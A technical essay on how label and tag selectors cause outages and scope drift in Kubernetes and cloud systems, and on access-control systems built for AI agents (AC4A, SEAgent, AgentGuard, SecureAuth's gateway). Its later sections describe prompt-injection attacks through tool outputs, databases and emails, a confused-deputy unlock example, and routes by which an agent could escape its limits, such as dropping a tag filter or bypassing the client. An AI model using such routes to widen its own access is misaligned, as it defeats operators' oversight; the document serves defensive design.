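| Selector | machines labelled "master" | pods with every label in their configuration | probably all namespaces not labelled "ignore" |
| Change | an upgrade removed the label | a migration added a label to the selector | the label disappeared from a system namespace |
| Symptom | site down for 314 minutes | incoming data failed for about 25 minutes | new control machines lacked essential pods |
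| When engineers found the cause | after the outage | after undoing the change | within nine and a half hours of noticing the fault |
| Fix | restored a backup | added pods, then undid the change | restored the label, as far as the record shows |

### Reddit: an upgrade removed a label

On 14 March 2023, engineers at Reddit upgraded the company's oldest and largest cluster from Kubernetes 1.23 to 1.24, and the site went down. *How a Kubernetes 1.24 upgrade broke Reddit for > 5h*, from Funky Penguin's Geek Cookbook, quotes Reddit's post-mortem at length and traces the outage to selectors in the cluster's network settings.

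In the Reddit cluster that failed in the 2023 Pi-Day outage, a few machines called route reflectors gave all the others the routes that pods need to reach pods on other machines. The network software, Calico, chose the reflectors by the label node-role.kubernetes.io/master, which marked the machines that run the API server and other management programs. Kubernetes 1.24 removed that label. As iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — the Pi-Day outage (Reddit, 2023)* explains, the selector then matched no machines, so the cluster had no reflectors and pods could no longer reach each other.

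Kubernetes still reported the machines as healthy, because their status reports don't travel over the pod network. The API server's logs showed writes timing out while the server tried to reach Open Policy Agent (OPA), a policy engine that checks changes during admission, so the engineers deleted OPA's webhook configuration. The site stayed down.

Kubernetes has no supported way to downgrade, so the engineers restored the cluster from a backup. The restore instructions were several years old and assumed different container software, so they had to rewrite the commands as they went. The restore presumably brought back the old label too, although nobody yet knew that the label mattered.

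The people who had set up the reflectors had moved to other jobs, and nobody had saved the configuration in a code repository. Engineers found the cause only while working on the post-mortem, when one of them remembered that the cluster used reflectors.

Kubernetes had announced the change long before the outage. *KEP-2067* (2020) planned to replace the label gradually. Version 1.20 would add a new label, node-role.kubernetes.io/control-plane, and a later version would remove the old one. It noted the risk that developers might be selecting machines by the old label and might not hear about the change. One precaution was to ask Twitter and Reddit users to post about it. Fourteen months before the outage, Ivanov (2022) told a developers' mailing list in *upcoming notable changes in kubeadm 1.24* that version 1.24 would remove the old label.

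The gradual replacement gave users time to adapt, but it also hid outdated selectors, which kept working because machines had both labels from version 1.20 to 1.23. The extent of the removal was also easy to misread, because KEP-2067's upgrade plan mentions removing the old label from new machines, while D2iQ's *Kubernetes major updates and deprecations* warned that upgrading would remove it from existing ones as well.

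Reddit had tested the upgrade on other clusters first, but only its largest and oldest clusters used route reflectors. Morrison (2026) uses the outage in *Stop reading changelogs* to introduce a simulator for testing upgrades, arguing that no test cluster can fully copy production. The simulator doesn't simulate networking, so it would probably have missed this fault too.

iximiuz Labs recommends searching a cluster's settings for any label that an upgrade will remove. At Reddit, a search of the code repositories would have found nothing, because the reflector settings existed only in the running cluster. The search has to cover the live system. iximiuz Labs also recommends regularly testing whether pods can reach each other, which would have pointed the engineers to the network straight away.

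### Grafana Cloud Logs: a selector gained a label

Grafana Cloud Logs stores log data for customers. Incoming data goes to pods called distributors, which check it and pass it on for storage. The system finds the distributors through a Kubernetes service, which directs traffic to whichever pods match its selector.

Grafana Labs' *How adding Kubernetes label selectors caused an outage in Grafana Cloud Logs* (2022) describes a migration that added the label gossip_ring_member=true to the distributors. Engineers wanted the label to help pods find each other and did not intend it to affect customer traffic. But a function in the company's configuration code copied all the labels on each service's pods into the service's selector. A pod must match every label in a selector, so the service stopped sending traffic to distributors that did not have the new label yet.

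Kubernetes was replacing the distributors in batches, and only 16 of the 140 had the label. These 16 received all the incoming data, while the other 124 were idle. If the load was evenly spread, each of the 16 received almost nine times its normal share. They ran out of memory and restarted repeatedly, so they never passed the health checks that Kubernetes required before replacing the next batch.

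The engineers did not yet know what was causing the memory failures, but they responded by adding more distributors. This worked because the added pods had the new label and took some of the load, so Kubernetes could continue replacing the old pods. The engineers undid the change to end the outage fully and give themselves time to investigate.

At first they suspected a sudden increase in data from customers, but the rate of incoming requests had not changed before the outage. They then counted the distributors receiving data and got 16, the same number that Kubernetes listed as updated. An automatic comparison of the old and new configurations showed the extra label in the selector. The company's tools attach such a comparison to every proposed change, so reviewers could have seen the label before the migration.

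The lasting fix was an option that leaves chosen labels out of the selector. Another team had already found the problem and added the option, but the engineer running the migration had not noticed. The migration had also caused a few errors in other environments, where distributors had more memory and kept running long enough for the update to finish. The engineers mistook those errors for the normal effects of an update.

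The new configuration would have worked once every distributor had the label. The outage happened because the label and the selector changed at the same time. Adding the label to every pod before adding it to the selector would have prevented the outage.

### Ministry of Justice: an exemption disappeared

On 25 February 2020, engineers at the Ministry of Justice were upgrading a cluster from Kubernetes 1.13 to 1.14 by replacing its control machines, then called masters. According to the Ministry's *Incident on 2020-02-25*, the first replacement worked, but the second started without Calico and other essential pods. They tried to roll back the upgrade, but every new master had the same fault, which left the cluster with one working master. The API server slowed down because some requests went to broken masters.

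OPA was blocking the pods because their namespace, kube-system, had lost the label openpolicyagent.org/webhook=ignore. The label normally exempted kube-system, which holds Kubernetes' own components, from OPA's rules. The ministry says only that the label had "somehow" disappeared. The team noticed the fault at 07:36 and resolved it by 17:07. The record does not include the fix or how much of that time went to diagnosis, but restoring the label would have let the pods start.

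Open Policy Agent's *Tutorial* shows why a missing label could have this effect. Its selector applies OPA to every namespace whose openpolicyagent.org/webhook label is "NotIn" a list containing only "ignore". NotIn also matches namespaces that lack the label. If the ministry used this selector, as the name of its label suggests, kube-system came under OPA's rules as soon as the label disappeared.

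In that set-up, OPA checks objects only when somebody creates or updates them, so a lost label would not have affected pods that were already running and could go unnoticed until the next upgrade or restart. Here the first new master had received its pods, so the label probably disappeared partway through the upgrade.

An exemption is safer if it does not depend on a label somebody has to add. An example in SUSE's documentation for Kubewarden, another policy engine, excludes kube-system using the label kubernetes.io/metadata.name, which holds the namespace's name. Kubernetes sets this label automatically, but the versions the ministry was using did not have it yet.

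An exemption can also last too long. According to Google Cloud's *Exclude namespaces from Policy Controller*, the policy engine adds an "ignore" label when an administrator exempts a namespace, but does not remove the label if the administrator ends the exemption. An administrator who checks only the list of exempt namespaces could therefore miss one that is still exempt.

### What an empty, absent or negative selector matches

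An empty Kubernetes selector, written "selector: {}", sets no requirements, so it matches every resource. Kubernetes' *LabelSelector* gives this as the general rule and adds that an absent ("null") selector, where the engineer leaves the line out, matches nothing.

Not every part of Kubernetes has followed this rule. A PodDisruptionBudget limits how many pods of a service may be down at once during planned maintenance, such as when engineers empty a machine to upgrade it. According to Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application*, an empty selector matched no pods in the beta version of the interface but matches every pod in the namespace in the stable version.

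| Where the selector appears | Absent | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| General rule for objects | nothing | everything |
| PodDisruptionBudget, beta version | nothing | nothing |
| PodDisruptionBudget, stable version | nothing | every pod in the namespace |
| Request to delete a collection of objects | everything | everything |

Kubernetes' *KEP-85* says that developers considered the beta behaviour a fault but could not fix it in the beta version, so they fixed it in the stable one. According to Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide*, the stable version arrived in Kubernetes 1.21 and the beta was removed in 1.25, so users had to switch. Anyone who changed only the version number in a file with an empty selector changed the budget from covering no pods to covering all of them.

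Moderne's *Find PodDisruptionBudget resources selecting every pod* describes a tool that searches for this mistake, which can block the removal of any pod in a namespace and stall upgrades. The Ministry of Justice also warned users of its platform about the change. A blocked upgrade is at least noticeable, but if a policy language made the same change to empty selectors in access rules, an agent with no permitted resources could gain access to all of them after an upgrade.

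The last row of the table shows a different risk. In a request to delete a collection of objects, the label selector "Defaults to everything", according to Kubernetes' *PodDisruptionBudget*. A program that builds such a request from a setting might send no selector if the setting is missing. The request then covers every object of that type in the namespace, unless a separate rule limits the caller.

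Negative requirements also match objects that lack the key, which probably caused the Ministry of Justice's outage. Kubernetes prevents one kind of mistake by rejecting In and NotIn requirements with an empty list of values. Its selectors have no general "or" operator, so "managed=agent,env=staging" selects only resources with both labels. An engineer who reads the comma as "or" will expect a much larger scope.

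### Missing and extra resources in an agent's scope

When a selector matches too little, resources disappear from the agent's view without an error. Suppose an agent had been managing Grafana's distributors and could see only those that matched the faulty selector. It would have seen 16 pods failing under heavy load, but not the 124 idle ones. Adding pods would have been a reasonable response, and it worked for the engineers. But the agent could not have compared the pods receiving data with all the pods that existed, which was the comparison that revealed the cause.

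Adding distributors did little harm, unlike the empty replacement database described earlier, because the extra pods were interchangeable and cost little compared with a long outage. A rule could require an agent to stop and consult someone with a complete view if its scope shrinks unexpectedly.

A selector that matches too much usually causes no failures at first. The Ministry of Justice noticed within minutes that its selector matched an extra namespace, because the selector determined which namespaces to restrict and the restriction stopped pods from starting. If a similar selector had determined which namespaces an agent could change, losing the label would have added kube-system to the agent's scope. Every pod would have kept running, and the team might not have noticed the problem until the agent deleted one.

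The effect of a missing label therefore depends on whether the selector grants or restricts access:

| | Matches too little | Matches too much |
|---|---|---|
| Selector grants access | agent cannot do its work | agent gains access that nobody intended |
| Selector restricts access | some resources lose protection | legitimate work stops |

Mistakes that stop work tend to get reported. The operator has to look for the other two kinds deliberately.

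During the Reddit outage, engineers deleted OPA's webhook configuration because the API server was waiting for a policy engine it couldn't reach. If OPA had been enforcing an agent's scope on that cluster, deleting the configuration would have removed the limit while everyone was busy with the outage. Funky Penguin's Geek Cookbook describes changing most of its own webhooks to "fail open", so that Kubernetes accepts changes when the policy engine is unreachable. That helps a cluster recover, but a webhook that limits an agent should refuse the agent's changes instead. Operators can also suspend the agent's credential before turning off the policy engine.

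### How a scope drifts

A scope drifts when it changes without anyone deciding to change the agent's access. This can happen when a platform removes a label, as Kubernetes did at Reddit, or when an engineer reuses an old tag for a new purpose. Cloud Native Now's *Pod Disruption Budgets* describes a related fault, in which a team deletes a program but not its disruption budget. If the budget's selector later matches another program's pods, it can block maintenance on them without anyone knowing why. Similarly, a forgotten access rule could give an old agent access to a new database.

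A rule can also drift when the set of actions it covers changes. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* (2026) documents a preview feature that controls who can use resources such as AI agents and tool servers. A policy can refer to a group of actions, such as "get" for every type of resource. When Redpanda adds a new type, the group grows, and a policy that permits the group would "silently widen". Redpanda therefore refuses to save such a policy unless it names one type of resource. It allows these groups in policies that forbid actions, because a larger group then only removes access.

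In Redpanda, many policies can link to one template, which sets the actions they permit. If an administrator adds an action to the template, every linked policy permits it, including any the administrator may have forgotten.

### Counting and comparing resources

The simplest check compares the size of the scope with the size that the operator expects. If the agent should manage between a and b resources, a monitoring program can raise an alert whenever

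|Scope(s, t)| < a or |Scope(s, t)| > b

The lower limit should be at least 1 for any agent that is supposed to have work, so that a selector matching nothing raises an alert. At Reddit, this alert would have shown that the cluster had lost its route reflectors. Kubernetes already records how many pods a disruption budget covers, in a field called expectedPods. This is a better check than the number of disruptions currently allowed, which is zero both when the selector matches no pods and when too few of the matching pods are healthy.

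When the number of resources a selector matches changes often, the operator can compare it with a count from another source. Grafana's service matched 16 distributors while Kubernetes was running 140. Either number might have looked normal alone, but comparing them would have revealed the fault. This check works only if the second count doesn't come from the same selector, because an error in the selector would make both counts wrong.

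A count cannot detect an exchange. If web-2 loses its tag and db-prod gains it, the scope still has the same number of resources. A monitoring program can find this by keeping the previous scope and calculating

joined = resources in Scope(s, t) but not in Scope(s, t − 1)

left = resources in Scope(s, t − 1) but not in Scope(s, t)

Resources that join the agent's scope deserve more attention than those that leave because they give the agent new access. An operator could require approval for any database that joins but only log a new web server. If several resources leave within a few minutes of each other, the monitoring program could pause the agent before it tries to replace them. The program needs a credential that lets it see all resources, and the agent must not be able to read that credential or the program's reports.

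An alert arrives after the scope has changed, so the most important tags also need protection from edits. When somebody updates a resource, Redpanda's rules check the tags it will have after the update, so a rule that forbids updates to anything tagged "production" does not block an update that removes the tag. An administrator can prevent this with a rule on changed_tags, the list of tags that an update adds, removes or alters. That list exists only for updates, so resources created with the wrong tag need a separate rule.

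### Testing with known resources

Counts and comparisons show what a selector matches, but not whether the service enforces it. To check enforcement, the operator can keep two disposable resources, one inside the scope and one outside, and regularly request both with the agent's credential. Open Policy Agent's tutorial tests its policy similarly, with one web address the policy should accept and one it should reject.

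An access test needs to request both a resource in the agent's scope and one outside it. If the agent's credential has expired, the service will refuse the out-of-scope request, so a test of that request alone will pass. The in-scope request will also fail, which reveals the problem.

The out-of-scope resource in the test should have no tags. If it were a server tagged env=production, the test would pass under the selector "env is not production", even though that selector lets the agent reach every untagged server. An operator can add a second test server with the production tag to cover both tagged and untagged resources. If the design is also meant to hide resources, the test should include a list request and the earlier comparison with an invented name.

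The test should cover deletion as well as reading, since the two may have different rules. Kubernetes can process a deletion request as a dry run, without saving the result. The test resource should still be disposable in case somebody omits the dry-run option.

### Rejecting conditions that can never match

A system can detect some mistakes before a rule takes effect. Suppose an administrator forbids contractors from reading transcripts tagged env=prod. In Redpanda's system, transcripts cannot have tags, so the condition is never true and the rule protects nothing. If the rule specifies transcripts as the resource type, Redpanda rejects it with an error saying that the clause can never match. If the rule doesn't specify a resource type, Redpanda saves it without a warning.

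Redpanda also rejects rules that read a tag without first checking that it exists. In a rule that forbids access, reading a missing tag causes an error, and Redpanda denies the request. A rule meant to protect a few tagged resources would therefore block access to every untagged one. The administrator has to write "has the tag env, and env equals prod" instead.

The validation misses some impossible conditions. Redpanda omits a true-or-false setting when it is false, so a condition that requires "enabled" to exist and be false can never match, but Redpanda still saves it. Validation also cannot detect a misspelled tag value. A resource could be tagged env=prdo, so a rule that uses this value is valid even if no such resource exists. A count of zero matches would reveal the mistake.

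A rule can also become impossible after somebody saves it, for example if an upgrade removes the attribute it depends on. Redpanda validates a policy only when somebody submits its text, not when they edit its name or description. Operators can find older faults by resubmitting every policy after an upgrade. They should then repeat the tests with known resources, because a policy saved in Redpanda takes time to reach the programs that enforce it.

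## AC4A, SEAgent and AgentGuard: access control built for agents

Unlike most of the systems described so far, which were built for people and ordinary programs, AC4A, SEAgent and AgentGuard (all published in 2026) were designed for AI agents. Each checks an agent's tool calls before they take effect. None hides a resource so completely that an agent can't tell whether it exists, and only the SEAgent paper measures how many attacks its system stopped.

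### AC4A: permissions for resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) organises an application's resources as a tree. A calendar might have years at the top, then months, then days. The path Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15) refers to the events on 15 October 2026. A question mark matches any value, so Year(?)::Month(January) refers to every January. A permission combines a path with an action, such as "read October 2026", and covers everything below that point in the tree.

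A path selects resources much as a tag does, but it can use data the resource already has. For example, every calendar event has a date, so nobody has to remember to add one.

Each application defines its own actions. Sharma and Grossman suggest read, write and create, with deletion included in write. An agent with only create permission can add an event but can't change existing ones. If a user grants write permission so that the agent can move one meeting, the agent could also delete another meeting that day. The permission lasts until somebody removes it.

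AC4A handles a request for calendar events as follows:

1. The agent calls the calendar with a start date and an end date.
2. AC4A intercepts the call and passes its name and arguments to a "permission function" written by the application's developer. The function returns the permissions that the call needs.
3. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent already has.
4. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, AC4A refuses it.

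Suppose the agent has permission to read events from January 2026 and asks for events from 1 January to 15 February. If the permission function works in whole months, the call needs permission for both January and February. Subtracting the January permission leaves February, so AC4A refuses the whole call and the agent does not receive January's events either.

The developer also writes the function that does the subtraction. To be safe, its result must satisfy

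Need − Have ⊆ Remaining ⊆ Need

The first part means the function may not drop anything the agent still lacks permission for. Sharma and Grossman write that the check is sound as long as the function returns nothing outside the original need, but that is only the second part. A function that always returned an empty set would meet their condition and allow every call.

AC4A also can't verify that a permission function is correct. In the published calendar example, the function checks the name of the call for certain words. A call needs create permission if its name contains "reserve", "create" or "add", and write permission if it contains "update", "edit" or "modify". Any other call needs only read permission, so an agent with read-only access to the calendar could use a call named "delete_event".

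AC4A checks permissions using a call's arguments, before the application looks anything up. An agent without permission to delete game 45 therefore gets the same refusal whether or not that game exists, as with role-based permissions in Kubernetes. AC4A is less flexible with lists. In one of the demonstrations, listing past games requires permission to read all of them, so an agent that may read only one game can't get a list containing just that game.

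### Covering parts of a web page

Many agents use websites through a browser instead of making calls to an application. For these agents, AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of a page to resources and actions. The file for Outlook's calendar links the "New event" button to the create action. It also links the calendar grid to the month shown, which AC4A reads from the page.

AC4A covers each part of the page that the agent may not use with a solid dark box marked with a cross. It checks again whenever the page or the agent's permissions change. An agent that may read only June 2026 can see the grid for June, but AC4A covers the grid when the agent moves to July. The save button stays covered in both months.

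The boxes hide the contents but show the agent that something is there. They also change only the page's appearance, so an agent that could read its code might find the text underneath.

AC4A leaves visible any part of the page that the file does not mention. This is convenient for headings and logos, but an outdated file can expose data. The Outlook file identifies the calendar grid by the name "ZlutZ", which looks machine-generated. If Microsoft changed that name, AC4A would no longer recognise the grid and would leave it visible. Sharma and Grossman consider the work of writing and maintaining these files their system's most significant practical limitation.

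### How AC4A handles refusals, and how it was tested

An agent that makes a forbidden call receives an error describing the access it lacked. Its system prompt determines what it does next. In "Ask" mode, it requests permission from the user. In "Skip" mode, it suggests a way to avoid the resource or asks how to proceed. In "Infer" mode, a language model drafts the missing permission and the user approves it.

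The fourth mode, "YOLO", grants the drafted permission without asking anyone, so the agent can obtain any permission it lacks by trying again. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that this mode provides no security beyond a log.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A in two demonstrations, both using the model GPT-5.4-mini. In the first, an agent played tic-tac-toe and tried to read and delete records of earlier games. In the second, it booked a flight using Outlook, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. It tried to read the July calendar when it had permission only for June, and to add an event when it had permission only to read. It also tried to book a flight and read a credit card. AC4A refused each request while the agent lacked permission.

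These demonstrations show that the mechanism works when the mappings are right. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves and did not compare AC4A with another system. They also did not measure how often the mappings are wrong, how much legitimate work AC4A blocks or how much it slows an agent down.

### SEAgent: following information between tools

AC4A checks each call separately. SEAgent also considers what happened earlier in the task, so it can block a sensitive action that follows from untrusted text. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give tools, agents and databases these labels:

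| Attribute | Applies to | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Object | tools | local, external, physical |
| Action | tools | read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity | tools | low, moderate, high |
| Privacy | tools, databases | general, personal |
| Integrity | tools, agents, databases | trusted, unfiltered |

"Unfiltered" means that nobody has verified the source, so it may contain an attacker's instructions. The databases hold text that an agent retrieves to help it answer.

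As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. A policy describes a path through this graph, the labels that must appear on it, and whether to allow the tool call, deny it or ask the user. One policy denies a call to any tool that writes or executes something and has moderate or high sensitivity, if unfiltered output from an external tool could have influenced the call. Other policies cover unfiltered databases, unfiltered agents, and emails sent after the agent has read sensitive personal data.

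In one test, a user installs a web search agent from an outside source. The agent has hidden instructions to ask another agent, which controls the smart lock, to unlock the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it uses the other agent as a confused deputy. SEAgent finds a path from an unfiltered agent to a highly sensitive tool and blocks the call.

SEAgent refuses calls but does not hide tools or resources. When it denies a call, it warns the user, but Ji and colleagues do not specify what message the agent receives. If a policy leaves the decision to the user, they can block the call, allow it once or always allow that pattern. Always allowing a pattern creates a permanent exception that overrides the general policies, so a hurried answer can weaken protection for later tasks.

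SEAgent allows a call if no policy matches it, which is the opposite of default deny, so a mistake in a policy can leave a tool unprotected. For example, the published policy against planted instructions uses an attribute called "integrality", but the published policy grammar accepts only "integrity". This may be only a typo in the paper, but in a working system, a condition that never matched would disable the protection without anyone noticing.

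### Labels from a model, checked by people

Ji and colleagues recommend that developers label their own tools. For their tests, they had OpenAI's o1 model propose labels and then had people correct them. To find out how much correction the model needed, they also had people label about 80 tools independently.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

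κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The overall score was 0.95, but the score for sensitivity, which most of the policies depend on, was only 0.77. In the published list of labels, the model and the people disagreed about at least one attribute for 17 tools, or roughly one in five.

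The model and the people gave different sensitivity ratings to six tools, and the model's rating was higher for five of them. For example, it rated a tool that moves a household robot as highly sensitive, while people rated it as moderately sensitive. Most of these disagreements would have been safe, because a rating that is too high may block legitimate work but does not let an attack through.

The exception was a tool that opens web pages, which an attacker could use to send somebody to a fraudulent site. People labelled it an "execute" tool of moderate sensitivity, but the model labelled it a "read" tool of low sensitivity, so the policy against planted instructions would not have applied to it. An operator with little time could start by checking the tools that the model labels as low sensitivity.

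When the human and model labels differed, Ji and colleagues treated the human label as correct. The scores therefore measure how often the model disagreed with people and don't account for mistakes in the human labels.

### What SEAgent blocked and what it cost

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates each tool and uses a central planner. They used two collections of simulated attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

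| Attack | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: instructions in a tool's output | 7–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: instructions in a database | 50–80% | 43–55% through the planner, 3–6% through an isolated tool | 0% |
| AgentDojo: all attacks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

SEAgent's zeros depend on correct labels, since Ji and colleagues tested the system "given proper labels". They used fixed attacks and did not test an attacker who studied the labels to find a harmful tool marked as low sensitivity. They tested attacks that pass from one agent to another only on the smart lock example.

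The SEAgent paper measured lost work using API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks with 52 tools. The first version of the test turned off SEAgent's memory, which carries information between requests.

| Tools needed | Correct calls: unprotected | Correct calls: IsolateGPT | Correct calls: SEAgent | Tasks wrongly flagged: IsolateGPT | Tasks wrongly flagged: SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 5.3% | 0% |
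| 2 | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

SEAgent took about as long as the unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT took at least twice as long. Both of SEAgent's false alarms occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest preventing these by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also let through instructions an attacker planted there.

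The results were worse with the memory on. Average accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent, and in tasks with two tools it was 50.0% versus 74.4%. The loss in two-tool tasks is large, though Ji and colleagues describe the average difference as modest. SEAgent also used about a third more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took about 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8 on single-tool tasks.

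In longer conversations between several agents, the memory reduced token use by 32% to 39% because each agent received only the relevant history. Checking the policies took less than a hundredth of a second. But the tools in this test had no labels and Ji and colleagues did not enforce any policies, so the test did not measure how much work the policies would have blocked.

For AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues report how many attacks succeeded but not how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. The second figure would be useful because their labels appear to prevent a common task. They label received emails as unfiltered and sending an email as moderately sensitive, so under the policy against planted instructions, SEAgent would block an agent from reading an email and then replying to it. The user could add an exception, but an attacker who put instructions in an email could then have the agent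 send a reply.

### AgentGuard: a central server for several agents

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the program that intercepts an agent's tool calls from the one that decides whether to allow them. A developer adds the intercepting program, called the client, to an agent with about ten lines of code. The client sends the details of each call to a central server and carries out the server's decision. One server can supervise agents on many machines.

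The server can check calls against rules based on the agent's identity and trust level, the tool's attributes and arguments, the address it will contact, and earlier calls in the session. It can also use a language model to assess cases that are hard to express as rules, and send others to a person for review. WhitzardAgent, the project that publishes AgentGuard, suggests human approval for operations that are risky but not clearly wrong. It also suggests rules that stop low-trust agents from running dangerous commands.

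The operator chooses when a person must review a call, whereas IsolateGPT requires human review only when its model requests it. A model that misses an attack may also fail to request review. If the server sends the text of a suspicious tool call to a model for assessment, an attacker's instructions in that text could influence the result, which can't happen with a fixed rule.

AgentGuard depends on the client, which runs alongside the agent and reports the agent's identity and trust level. If the agent can change the client, or run a command that does not pass through it, the server can't protect the resource. Luo and colleagues do not describe what the client does when it can't reach the server, so operators should find out.

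The AgentGuard paper compares the system's features with those of ten others but doesn't measure attacks stopped, work lost or time added. Each call requires a round trip to the server, and a review by a model or person would add more delay.

| System | Does it hide resources? | Who assigns labels? | How often are they wrong? | What does the agent receive when refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A | it covers parts of web pages, but the boxes are visible | application developers, or outsiders for web pages | not measured | a description of the missing access, or a marked box |
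| SEAgent | no | a model, then people | the model disagreed with people on about one tool in five | not specified |
| AgentGuard | no | not specified | not measured | not specified |

### Tags on tools

SEAgent's labels describe tools, not the particular servers or files that the tools act on. SecureAuth's commercial gateway, which connects agents to MCP servers, takes the same approach. Administrators can tag a tool or a whole MCP server, for example as "prod", and write one rule for everything with that tag, but tagging an MCP server does not tag the databases behind it.

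According to SecureAuth's *Policy Tags*, the gateway also has built-in tags. Each tool in SecureAuth's catalogue is tagged as read-only, write or destructive, and also as external if it communicates outside the organisation. For other tools, the gateway uses hints from the MCP server. SecureAuth does not verify these hints, so a server can describe a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. A rule that allows read-only tools would then allow that tool.

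The gateway reads a tool's hints only when it first discovers the tool. If a developer later adds file deletion to a read-only tool and updates the hint, the tool keeps its old tag until an administrator changes it.

A tool whose server sends no hints gets no built-in tags. A rule that allows only read-only tools excludes it, but a rule that denies destructive tools does not block it, just as an AWS rule against stopping production servers does not apply to untagged ones. Similarly, when an organisation deletes one of its own tags, allow rules that use the tag stop granting access and deny rules stop blocking it. Before an administrator confirms the deletion, the gateway lists the affected policies and highlights the active deny rules.

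SecureAuth creates an "Allow all" rule by default. If an administrator adds a rule for read-only tools but leaves "Allow all" on, agents can still use all the other tools.

### Why permission to use a tool is not enough

A rule that lets an agent use a "stop_server" tool does not limit which servers the tool can stop. Like the backup tool described earlier, it can reach db-prod if its own credential covers every server.

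A rule can narrow this by checking the arguments. SecureAuth's *Policies* gives examples that restrict messages to certain Slack channels and file operations to paths that begin with "/workspace/". These checks can miss harmful calls. The path "/workspace/../secrets" passes the check but leads outside the folder, unless another program resolves or rejects it. Another example blocks database queries containing the word "drop", but a query can delete every row in a table without using that word.

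SecureAuth's guidance is also inconsistent about rule conditions that cause errors. One passage says the gateway skips the rule, and another says a deny rule still blocks the call. Operators should test which happens, because skipping a deny rule could let the call through.

Even a correct condition can check only what is in the call. The argument "db-prod" does not include the database's tags, so the rule must list permitted names or look up the tags elsewhere. Restricting the tool's own credential to resources tagged managed=agent is safer, as is narrowing it for each call with a session policy on AWS. The service that controls the resource then checks the tag, whichever tool sends the request.

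AC4A also attaches permissions to resources, so a restriction on October's events applies to every calendar tool. With rules based on tool arguments, the operator must write a condition for each tool and remember to add one for any new tool.

Kubernetes has a proposal for controlling agents' access to tools, with a prototype that its developers warn against using in production. The prototype's standard inline rules can match a tool's name but not its arguments. In an example from Kubernetes, a rule that allows the tool "get-sum" lets the agent add any numbers. The same kind of rule for "stop_server" would let the agent call it on any server. The rules also list tools by name instead of by tag, so an administrator has to add each new tool.

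### Filtering the list of tools

Red Hat (2025) describes a gateway that returns every tool from every connected MCP server unless it filters the list by the caller's identity. Learn Cloud Native (2026) describes agentgateway, which filters the list and checks permission again when the agent calls a tool, as Uppala's proxy does.

Kubernetes' *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking* proposal leaves filtering the tool list as future work. In its example, one MCP server offers the tools "add" and "subtract", and an agent may use only "subtract". A call to "add" fails, but the agent can still see both tools because agents can request the full list by default.

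SecureAuth's gateway can't fully filter an agent's tool list when permission depends on a call's arguments. For example, the agent hasn't yet specified a Slack channel when it requests the list, so the gateway can't check whether the channel is permitted. The gateway lists the tool and checks each call when the agent makes it.

Filtering hides a tool but not necessarily the resources behind it. If an operator hides "delete_database" but leaves "list_databases", the agent can still find db-prod. An agent that can't list databases can still act on one if it has a general tool that runs commands on any database it names.

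### A filter chosen by the agent

SecureAuth also lets an agent connect to a shorter list of tools by adding a tag to the gateway's address:

```
https://your-gateway-url/gateway/mcp?tags=dev
```

The agent then receives only tools tagged "dev", or tools on servers with that tag. This saves space in the model's context and helps with agents that can accept only a limited number of tools. But SecureAuth's *Connect an agent* warns that an agent that drops this filter "gets everything its policies allow". The tools available to the agent are

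available tools = requested tools ∩ tools allowed by policy

An agent that can edit its own configuration can remove "?tags=dev" and request every tool. It probably would not need another credential, because SecureAuth's *Authenticate agents to the MCP gateway* explains that the addresses with and without tags have the same authorization metadata. Only the second set in the formula limits what the agent can do.

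AWS's filter for listing servers is voluntary in the same way, unlike the selector that a Kubernetes operator can require.

To create a similar boundary in SecureAuth, an administrator can turn off "Allow all" and write a rule that allows the agent to use only tools tagged "dev". To test the boundary, the administrator can connect with the agent's credential but without "?tags=dev", then try to call a tool that lacks the tag.
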